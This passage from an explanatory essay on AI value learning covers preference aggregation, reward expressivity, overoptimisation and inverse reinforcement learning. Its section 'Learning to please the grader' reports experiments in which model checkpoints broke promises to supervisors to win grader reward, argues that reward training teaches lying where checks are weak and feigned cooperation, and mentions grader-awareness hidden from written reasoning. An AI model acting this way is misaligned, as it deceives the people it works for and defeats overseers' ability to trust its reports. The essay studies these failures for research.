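|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
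| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can match all three results. B always beats C, so its score must be much higher than C's. If A beats B, A's score must be higher still, and A should beat C nearly every time, but it doesn't. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the procedure settles such conflicts by ranking answers on their average share of wins against the alternatives, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. A's shares add up to 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6) and B's to 1.4 (0.4 + 1.0), so B ranks above A.

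Suggesting a talk with the doctor may well be a good compromise. But if the developer had left out the false reassurance, which nobody ranks first, telling the truth would have won by 60% to 40%. What the agent does therefore depends on which bad answers the developer happened to include.

People who object to lying could also get the result they want by lying about their preferences. If they claimed to prefer the false reassurance to the referral, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, leaving the truth ranked first with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have this kind of incentive to misreport their views.

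Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students have rich parents and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to each of the other 80%, who find it boring. Including it would add an average of 1.2 points per student (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of the comparisons would go against it. The researchers proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average value.

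Averaging can be harmless if the variation in people's judgements is random and affects every answer in the same way, as when tired raters misjudge all answers equally often. The scores will then generally rank the answers by their average value. A rule against lying, however, affects false answers much more than true ones.

One remedy is to fit a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a public set of comparisons in which half the raters had chosen the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. The new method detected more unexplained variation in the combined data than in either half. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, an ordinary score fitted to all the data ranked the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. One version of the new method cut this to 13.4% when it ranked answers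 by a score near the bottom of each one's range, and it remained nearly as good at recognising helpful answers.

Without that cautious step, the same version preferred the harmful answer in 32.1% of cases. Detecting a disagreement helps only if somebody also decides what to do about it, and caution isn't always the right decision. Using a score near the bottom of the range gives the people who object most strongly a lot of influence, and some strong objections are prejudices.

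Developers can also keep the values separate during training. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) describes training five copies of a language model, each with a reward for a different moral value, and then combining their answers to suit the context.

### Rules that an ordinary reward can't express

Even a single person with settled views may follow a rule that no ordinary reward can express. An ordinary (Markov) reward depends only on the present situation and action.

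Suppose an agent marks two late essays, and the teacher wants it to treat the pupils alike. It may penalise both or excuse both, but it mustn't penalise one and excuse the other. The designer gives points for each of the four possible decisions:

| | Penalise | Excuse |
|---|---|---|
| First essay | a | b |
| Second essay | c | d |

The fair policies score a + c and b + d, while the unfair ones score a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d. If both fair policies scored more than both unfair ones, the fair pair would have the larger total, which is impossible. So some unfair policy will score at least as high as one of the fair ones, whatever points the designer chooses.

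Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used an example with the same structure to prove that ordinary rewards can't express some tasks. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. When they generated random tasks in small artificial environments, they found inexpressible ones under nearly all the conditions they tried, so the problem isn't confined to specially constructed cases. But they also found an efficient method that either produces a suitable reward or shows that none exists, provided the designer can describe the environment and the task exactly.

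The usual repair is to include more of the past in the situation. If the agent can see how it treated the first essay, the designer can give it a point for treating the second one the same way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines how far this repair goes, starting from a person's preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy four standard conditions of rational choice, a suitable reward always exists, as long as it can depend on the entire history. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step improves the history so far. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth condition, about how the value of later events changes when something happens first.

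Including the past in the description of the situation answers much of the objection about history, but it creates too many histories for a learner to try them all. Ten yes-or-no decisions already produce 1,024, and the number doubles with each further decision. The designer therefore has to choose which parts of the past to keep. Language models have an advantage because their situation is the text so far, which includes any promise made earlier in the conversation, though usually not one the model made to somebody else last week.

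A longer memory doesn't help with rules that forbid trade-offs. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to treat as many people as possible while keeping the chance of leaking their records at or below 1%. It has three plans:

| Plan | People treated | Chance of a leak | Hospital's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 1% | 1st |
| Cautious | 10 | 0% | 2nd |
| Risky | 30 | 1.1% | 3rd |

If each person treated is worth one point, the standard plan beats the cautious one only if the penalty for a leak is less than 200 points, and beats the risky one only if the penalty is more than 18,000, so no penalty makes it beat both. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits of this kind can violate two of the standard conditions. One of these is that small changes in probability should never cause a sudden jump in what a person prefers.

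The designer can get round this by imposing the limit separately, so that the agent maximises its reward only among the permitted plans. The reward then no longer covers everything the hospital cares about. A defender of rewards could also question the limit. Hardly anyone thinks a 1.1% risk is drastically worse than a 1% risk, so the hospital may have drawn a sharp line only because it is easier to enforce. This argument is less convincing for a rule such as "never torture anyone", which many people would refuse to break for any number of small benefits.

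### Values without a common scale

One of the four standard conditions is that a person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people cannot always do this. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not think them equally good.

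If she thought the two lives were equally good, an extra £100 for moving should decide it, but it probably wouldn't. A single scale can't represent this, because adding any amount to one of two equal numbers makes it larger.

If a form makes her pick one option, her answer won't show that she has no settled preference. If people like her choose each country half the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score. An agent trained on that score would recommend moving as soon as somebody added the £100. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such systems would steer people towards options before they have formed a preference. Similarly, people in the kidney study often wanted to flip a coin in cases where the models chose an option.

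They also object that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. The widower might say, "Please just tell me, I can't bear not knowing." Someone who had preferred the referral to spare his feelings might now favour the truth, while someone who had preferred it because they thought the news should come from a doctor might not. The score for the referral is the same for either reason. A scoring network could learn the distinction from comparisons that included such requests, but a developer would have to think to collect them.

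Having to act does not force an agent to rank the options, since it can ask the person or lay out the options without recommending either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single rewards for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or helping with mathematics homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They object to treating such a reward as a summary of everything a person values.

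The danger grows with the agent's scope. Suppose an assistant typically earns 9 points for helping with homework and 4 for comforting the bereaved, and plans ahead to maximise its total. It would then have an incentive to steer people towards homework. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest agents that rank outcomes within each kind of task but have no preference between tasks. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such agents at scale.

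### Small errors under strong optimisation

Even if an ordinary reward could express everything that matters in some task, the developer would have to learn it from a limited number of judgements, and the learned score would contain errors. These errors can do more than a little damage even when they are small on average.

Suppose an assistant can give 1,000 different answers to a question. The learned score is exactly right for 999 of them, the best of which is worth 5 points. It gives the remaining answer 6 points when it is really worth −4. The average error is 10/1,000, or 0.01 points. But an assistant that maximises the score will always give the bad answer, which is worth 9 points less than the best one.

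The reward's average error is measured over answers drawn evenly from the whole set, but the agent searches for the highest score, so it finds terrible answers that were mistakenly scored highly.

An accurate enough score guarantees that the agent loses little. If every answer makes up at least a share p of the test and the average error is e, the agent can lose at most e/p. In the example this is 0.01/0.001, or 10 points. To guarantee a loss of less than one point, the developer would have to bring the average error below 0.001, or below one millionth if there were a million equally likely answers. The number of possible paragraphs is far larger, so a good average on a test guarantees practically nothing about a chatbot. These limits describe the worst case, and a real scoring network's errors may not fall where they do the most harm.

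*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) shows this kind of failure in a small simulated grid with obstacles, where a "caregiver" rewarded an agent for reaching a green square. Meanwhile, the agent trained a network to predict these rewards, and when the caregiver left, it went on learning from the predictions. When the network had been trained on only a twelfth of the usual data, the predicted rewards rose while the agent reached the square less and less often. In one case the agent had learned to go round in loops. With the full data, it reached the square as often as if the caregiver had stayed.

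More data is therefore one good reply, at least in a world this small. Developers of language models also commonly penalise the agent for moving far from the model it started as. For each answer, the agent then maximises

score − β × log(new probability / original probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gave the bad answer once in 1,000 tries and the best answer otherwise. With β at 1, the trained agent gives the bad answer about 0.3% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 96% of the time. A strong penalty is safer, but it also holds back the improvements that the developer wanted.

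Another reply is to keep collecting judgements as the agent changes. Once the agent starts giving the bad answer, raters will compare it with other answers, and the bad answer's score will fall. This works well when raters can recognise a bad answer and nothing irreversible happens before the score falls.

### Learning to please the grader

Even a reward with no errors would not determine what the agent learns to pursue. One agent might tell the truth because people value honesty, and another because truthful answers are rewarded. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both agents behave identically and receive the maximum reward, so training on that reward cannot favour the first.

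Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, it was the other way round.

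The experiment used two sets of opposed preferences because a simpler test had given misleading results. A model that read only about the grader's tastes tended to infer that everyone else shared them. Stating the preferences in the prompt wouldn't work either, since a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it predicts the testers want.

The researchers then put the copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

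| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

More reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, but their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

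These figures come from intermediate versions of one model on coding tasks, so they don't describe how released chatbots behave. But they do show that this kind of training can produce a model that acts to score well with its grader. The 9% is also worrying, because an ordinary honesty test rewards honesty and so would have made the later version look more trustworthy than the earlier one.

The post *Reward Function Design* explains why such motives might be hard to train away. If a reward depends only on outward behaviour, punishing lies amounts to punishing the lies that somebody catches. Suppose an agent gains 2 points by lying and loses 10 if the grader notices. Lying raises its expected reward whenever the grader notices fewer than one lie in five, so training teaches the agent to lie where checks are poor. The post predicts that nearly all current kinds of reward will eventually produce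 agents that pretend to cooperate. This prediction goes far beyond the evidence from o3, but the simpler point about undetected lies is hard to dispute.

The post also considers two remedies. A reward could depend partly on the agent's internal states, as human social instincts do according to the post, so that intending to deceive would itself be unrewarding. Or developers could stop training before the agent's motives fit the reward too closely. The post describes simply stopping early as too crude, and suggests that more selective limits might help but create other problems. Højmark and colleagues mention another partial remedy, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model then has less reason to learn that high scores come from defying its instructions, though it may still generalise in undesirable ways.

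Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one. Penalising bad motives in the written reasoning would miss such cases, and it might teach a model to leave its motives out instead of changing them.

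### Internalised approval and explicit moral rewards

An agent that behaves well only to please a grader has no reason to continue when there is no grader. Children, by contrast, usually keep many of their parents' values after they leave home. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built their agent to study how this could happen. Its total reward was

reward from the environment + caregiver's reward (if present) or predicted reward (if absent)

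An agent without the prediction network soon stopped going to the green square after the caregiver left, because nothing rewarded it for doing so. The agent with the network kept going there. After training with one obstacle, it also learned in grids with five, and did about as well as an agent that still received the caregiver's real rewards.

The researchers then gave the learner another agent to help. A boulder blocked that agent's way, and the learner had to pick up the boulder and move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other agent reached its goal. After the caregiver left, learners with the network kept helping in new layouts, while those without it stopped.

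This is closer to having a value than to pleasing whoever is watching. But the agent still maximises a learned score, with the same risk of error as before. What it learns also depends on when the caregiver shows approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver would more naturally praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder. Their agent would then conclude that the goal was to move boulders, and might keep moving them when nobody needed to get past. To avoid this, it would have to work out why the caregiver was pleased.

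Designers can avoid learning from approval by writing a moral reward themselves. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi wrote such rewards for language models in simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) describes their rewards as separate designs based on different moral frameworks, including utilitarianism, which judges acts by total welfare, and deontology, which judges them by duties.

The prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, shows how such rewards can work. In the table, the agent's partner always makes the same move. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both payoffs. The duty-based reward is the agent's own payoff, minus 4 if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.

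| Agent's move | Partner's move | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Utilitarian reward | Duty-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A selfish agent defects against both the cooperator and the defector. The duty-based agent cooperates with the cooperator and defects against the defector, but it can learn this only if it sees the partner's previous move. The utilitarian agent cooperates with both, so it gets nothing against the defector, which gets 5 points every round. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that earlier studies found this pattern in language models: ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could also leave the models open to exploitation.

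An explicit reward is easy to inspect and avoids the errors of a scoring network, but it contains only what its designer put in. The designer has to choose the moral theory and the size of the penalty. A penalty of 1 instead of 4 would have made betraying the cooperator worthwhile.

Designers can also use a moral formula without reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that calculates the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral one, then trains copies of GPT-4o to imitate them. This training doesn't involve searching for high scores, but the models must extrapolate in situations unlike the examples they were trained on.

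How far this training extends beyond games is uncertain. Tennant and colleagues found that their models kept the moral behaviour in similar games, but *MoralReason* argues that the games were too alike to show that the models had learned anything general. Its own method rewards the reasoning behind a decision as well as the decision itself. This worked for utilitarian and deontological aims but not for virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do and is much harder to turn into a formula.

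## The limits of inferring values from behaviour and judgement

An agent trained on a reward may learn to please whoever gives the reward. In inference-based value learning, the agent treats what people do and say as evidence of what they value. It has less reason to fool them, because deceiving people doesn't change what they value. But the same evidence can fit very different values, and collecting more of it often doesn't help tell them apart.

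### Many rewards for one way of behaving

Skalse and Abate (2024) set out the problem formally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person has a reward function R that the learner can't see. Her policy depends on R, the effects of her actions, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. To infer R from her policy, the learner needs an observation model, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model.

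The simplest observation model assumes that people always choose the best action. R then fits the behaviour if, in every situation s and for every available action a,

value of the action she takes in s ≥ value of a in s

The value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus γ times the value of the best way to continue.

Suppose that every Sunday a man can stay at home, which is worth 0 to him, or drive to see his mother. The drive is worth a and the visit, one step later, is worth b. With a discount factor of 0.9, going is worth a + 0.9b. If he always goes, the learner can conclude only that a + 0.9b is at least 0. He may enjoy the visit and hate the drive, or the other way round. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every action is then optimal. Ng and Russell pointed this out when they introduced the problem in 2000.

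A more forgiving observation model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually choose well but make mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake:

probability of an action = e^(β × its value) / (sum of e^(β × value) over all available actions)

A higher β means the person chooses the higher-reward option more reliably. If the man goes on 73% of Sundays and β is 1, going must be worth 1 point more than staying. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it predicts he would go half the time. Under this model, the learner can work out how much he cares from his lapses, which it couldn't do from a perfect record.

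The equation a + 0.9b = 1 still has infinitely many solutions. The drive could be worth −0.8 and the visit 2, or the drive 10 and the visit −10. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the reward only in the world where it learned it, because every reward that fits ranks all possible policies in the same order. They also prove that the guarantee doesn't extend to new worlds. If the mother moves in next door, the drive disappears, and a robot that planned the man's Sundays would take him to see her every week under the first solution and keep him away from her under the second.

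### Values and mistakes

Watching the man after his mother moved would settle that question, so observing people in more situations does remove some ambiguity. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered what would remain if a learner had unlimited computing power and unlimited data about how people behave. He called this the easy version of the problem. A system meant to improve on a person's decisions has to find, as Christiano puts it, a better policy than the one it is learning from, because a perfect copy of the person would repeat her mistakes. The system therefore has to decide which of her actions were mistakes, and even a complete list of her actions wouldn't show this.

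Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function paired with a planner. The planner turns her reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, biases and weaknesses. A pair fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces exactly what she does.

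Suppose a man buys cigarettes every Friday night and throws away the rest of the packet every Saturday morning. Most people would say that he values his health but gives in when he is tired. Three other pairs predict the same acts:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he in fact does at each moment, 0 for anything else |
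| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Performs these acts whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything |

Under these pairs of planner and reward function, the person is perfectly rational, is perfectly irrational, or has no values. All the pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation can tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A machine that relies only on this evidence to serve the person's values can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

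When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Surprisingly, the paper shows that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three odd pairs are barely longer than that description, because a few lines of code can build each of them from the behaviour.

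The sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the man's weaknesses is in each situation. These details are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about which choices are irrational, and individuals change their own minds about it. A description of the man's behaviour doesn't specify how strong his weaknesses are or which of his choices are irrational.

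Suppose the behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, each odd pair takes 1,020 and the sensible explanation takes 1,300. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve a theory's starting probability for each extra bit. Each odd pair would then be 2²⁸⁰ times as probable as the sensible explanation. Because the odd pairs and the sensible explanation all fit the data perfectly, no amount of data would change those odds.

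Favouring simpler explanations doesn't even settle whether the man likes being healthy. Each pairing of desires with a way of planning has a mirror image in which he wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. In the mirror image of the sensible explanation, he wants to be ill but is bad at pursuing it, except on Friday nights. Its program is only slightly longer, because it needs just two more minus signs.

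The result is limited because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd pairs are nearly as short as possible in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but they only argue informally that the sensible explanation is long. The result also covers only what a learner can infer from behaviour and simplicity. People infer one another's values and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and think that a fairly small set might be enough for a machine.

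### Bayesian models of other minds

Psychologists have tried to write down some of these assumptions. In Bayesian theory of mind, an observer applies Bayes' rule to combinations of a person's possible desires and beliefs. The model of how a child could learn a neighbour's welfare weights is an example.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. Suppose he would take the anchovies 80% of the time if he liked them and 5% of the time, by mistake, if he didn't. An observer who started with no idea of his tastes should now be 94% confident that he likes them. An observer who had often heard him complain about anchovies, and so started out only 5% confident, should now be 46% confident. If the second observer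 thought that Ben made such mistakes 1% of the time, they should be 81% confident.

These models can account for failure as well as error. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues model people as planners who do a limited search for a plan, act, and then plan again. A learner using this model can infer a person's goal even if the person never reaches it. For example, if a woman buys flour, eggs and icing but forgets the sugar, the learner can still infer that she was probably going to bake a cake.

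Bayesian models are a good practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, but they don't refute the theorem. Ben's behaviour is consistent with his always taking the food he hates. The observer treats this as very unlikely only by assuming so from the start, and also has to assume how often Ben makes mistakes. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner would need, so it matters a great deal how accurate they have to be.

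### When the observation model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined which false assumptions a learner can make about people's behaviour and still learn what they value. If it assumes that people always choose the best action, any error in that assumption can mislead it. Assuming Boltzmann rationality leaves more room for error. Even if the formula gets the frequency of every mistake wrong, the learner can still identify the best actions, as long as the person takes them more often than any others. This holds whether she is more careful about large decisions or small ones.

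All the standard models fail if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proved that the inferred values are not guaranteed to be nearly correct, however small the error in the discount factor. In 2022 they had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would be enough.

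The example of the man who visits his mother on 73% of Sundays shows why. His real discount factor is 0.9, but suppose the learner is set to 0.91. It looks for a value a for the drive and a value b for the visit that satisfy a + 0.91b = 1. One solution is a = −181 and b = 200, since −181 + 182 = 1. With his real discount factor, the same values make the trip worth −181 + 180, or −1. A machine that adopted these values and later learned his real discount factor would calculate that he should stay at home.

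Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Nearly all pairs of reward functions chosen at random are about 0.5 apart. Any error in the discount factor or about the effects of actions can leave the learned reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, which makes it no better than a random guess.

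Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Suppose a woman gives to 50.1% of the beggars she passes, but in the learner's sample she gives to only 49.9%. The learner concludes that she would rather not give. This case isn't very worrying, since she is nearly indifferent and loses little either way. But Skalse and Abate prove that similar reversals remain possible even if the learner considers only reward functions of a fixed overall size.

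These are worst cases, and a learner that preferred modest values would never choose −181 for a drive. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors but a less wrong model led to smaller ones. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile in practice, but the proofs show that a designer can't assume a good model is good enough without checking.

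Good models of people are also hard to find. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, and many people don't have a constant discount factor. Someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. No constant discount factor fits both choices. A learner that assumed a constant factor would have to treat one choice as a mistake or wrongly infer that the person values different things in the two cases.

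### Values that nobody has had a chance to show

Even perfect inference from behaviour would cover only the situations in which people have acted. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had to run away from one. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because a program that picks songs needs to know only about music, while a very capable agent could bring about things nobody has ever seen.

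One solution is to use statistics about other people. Spotify, for example, uses the tastes of people with similar listening histories to predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy. De Font-Reaulx thinks this works less well for highly personal circumstances and can't work for a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe, because there are no earlier cases to learn from.

He proposes that machines infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion would threaten the cousin's health. Many values are instrumental in this way, which means that people hold them because they expect one thing to help bring about another. His formula for the value V of an outcome o is

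V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

where r(o) is the value that o has for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value of what happens with x if it doesn't.

In his example, a woman called Miriam is deciding whether to get a flu vaccination. Suppose she values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Then:

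expected value with the vaccine = 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5

expected value without it = 0.20 × (−10) = −2

Impact = −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5

If vaccination has no value for its own sake, its total value is 1.5. A machine could calculate this from how Miriam feels about flu, without any record of her visiting a clinic. If she were already immune, the vaccine would not change her risk and would be worth 0.

Inference also works in the other direction, so a machine that sees Miriam get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx complains that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss this step, because it may record only that being vaccinated is rewarding. If a new strain made the vaccine useless, a machine that had assigned the 1.5 points to vaccination itself would still book her an appointment, while one that had learned her reason would not.

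The calculation uses Miriam's beliefs, which may be false. If she thought the vaccine raised her risk to 25%, its value to her would be −2.5 − (−2), or −0.5. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should then follow her actual preference or the one she would have if she knew the facts.

The proposal is convincing for scorpions and catastrophes, which threaten things almost everybody wants. It is less useful for anything people value for its own sake. If Miriam hates needles so much that r is −2, vaccination is worth −0.5 to her and she will refuse it. Knowing how she feels about flu doesn't help the machine predict this. If the machine assumed r was 0, it would wrongly infer from her refusal that she didn't mind flu.

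Many moral values seem to be of this kind. A man may tend a friend's grave for 30 years because he promised the friend he would, although the friend will never know and nobody else cares. The value is all in r, and the machine can learn it only from evidence about promises. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values are less complicated than AI researchers think, because a few basic ones generate the rest. He may be right about most everyday preferences, but he doesn't show that the list of basic values is short, or that people share it.

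Some values were once instrumental but no longer depend on the results people expect. Participants in the experiment by Cushman and colleagues showed a physical aversion to acting out violence that they knew was harmless, although the formula gives such acts an impact of 0. A machine that always assumed Miriam's kind of reasoning would have predicted no aversion.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

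Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested how well a machine could infer one social value from behaviour and apply it elsewhere. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had suggested that Latino participants would be more altruistic on average.

Participants played a video game in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk much further for each one. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time and so reduced the participant's own score. The other cook, secretly a computer program, signalled for help whenever it walked past the counter with empty hands.

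In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group from 2,958 recorded trips with an onion, 476 of which ended with the participant giving it away. If having the resource was worth 1 to a participant, the other cook having it was worth 0.08 in the White group's reward function and 0.27 in the Latino group's.

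Agents that used these rewards kept the same difference in six new kitchen layouts without further training. The researchers also tested them in a new game, where at each step an agent could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The agent that had learned from Latino participants donated more often.

This usefully demonstrates that a machine can infer something like a welfare weight from ordinary behaviour and apply it to a different task. But the researchers chose the features that the reward could depend on, and they specified by hand that an onion in one game corresponded to money in the other. They didn't ask the participants to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents gave as much as the participants would have. Oliveira and colleagues mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local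 gift-giving tradition.

The figures don't support strong claims about the two cultures either. The spread within each group was more than twice the gap between their averages, so many White participants shared more than many Latino ones. Women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers found that gender may also have affected how people played. Nobody earned money for making soup, so generosity had no financial cost.

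Another result raises a question about the observation model. In the second round, the participants moved to the harder kitchen, where the other cook helped half of them. In the third round, back in the easier kitchen, those who had been helped shared about twice as many onions as in the first round, while the others hardly changed. Each round lasted one minute, so a learner that equated sharing with concern for others would conclude that one minute had greatly increased these people's altruism. But they might have cared just as much all along and only later noticed what the counter was for, or they might have been returning a favour.

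### What moral judgements add

Moral judgements can provide some information about people's values that behaviour does not, because people can judge acts they have never had the chance to perform.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, show how badly a learner can go wrong without such information. In their example, a customer can buy a trinket worth $60 to her for $30, or steal it and risk a penalty equivalent to $100. Buying gains her $30. Stealing gains her $60 minus the expected penalty, which is $100 times the chance of being caught, so a selfish customer will steal whenever that chance is below about 30%. A machine that inferred its values from such customers would learn to shoplift. Most real shoplifters would probably say that stealing is wrong if the machine also asked them.

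Arnold and colleagues argue more generally that people evaluate an act by the agent's intentions and reasons, the norms that apply, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Outward behaviour is a poor guide to these. For example, one person who finds a patient in pain runs to fetch a nurse, while another sits and holds the patient's hand, but both are following a norm of helping people who suffer. A learner that only observed their actions might learn what to do in a similar case without learning the norm behind it.

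But the learner needs an observation model for judgements as well. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. The man who buys cigarettes on Fridays may say on Saturdays that smoking is stupid. A learner could infer that buying them was a mistake. It could equally infer that he finds saying so rewarding in itself, or that he says it only because his wife is listening. To prefer the first explanation, it has to assume that people's judgements usually express what they value, and that assumption doesn't follow from the evidence.

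The learner also has to assume something about how people get from values to verdicts. Suppose a woman says that it is permissible to throw the switch in the trolley case and wrong to push the man off the footbridge, and that the same six strangers appear in both cases. One learner's observation model contains only welfare weights. It assumes that she permits an act if the people it saves count for at least as much as the people it kills. If each of the five has weight w and the man who dies has weight m, she should permit the act when

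5w − m ≥ 0

This number is the same for the push and the switch, so she should permit both or condemn both, and no choice of weights fits what she said.

Allowing for mistakes makes matters worse. Suppose the learner assumes that she permits an act with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(5w − m)))

Since p is the same in both cases, the probability that she permits the switch and condemns the push is p × (1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, which requires 5w − m to be 0. If the learner also assumes that she counts all strangers equally, then m equals w, so w must be 0. The values that best explain her verdicts therefore give strangers' lives no weight at all. She meant something quite different, which the learner had no way to represent.

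A second learner allows for rules by subtracting a penalty c from the score of any act that breaks one. With every stranger's weight set at 1, saving five people and killing one scores 4, so she will condemn the push if it breaks a rule and c is above 4. This learner finds too many answers, whereas the first found none. Here are four of them, with their predictions for the trapdoor case, where a switch drops the man onto the track, and for a push that would save 20 people.

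| Inferred rule | Trapdoor, five saved | Push, 20 saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing someone to his death has a penalty of 10 | Permit | Permit |
| Never push someone to his death | Permit | Condemn |
| Using someone's death as a means has a penalty of 10 | Condemn | Permit |
| Never use someone's death as a means | Condemn | Condemn |

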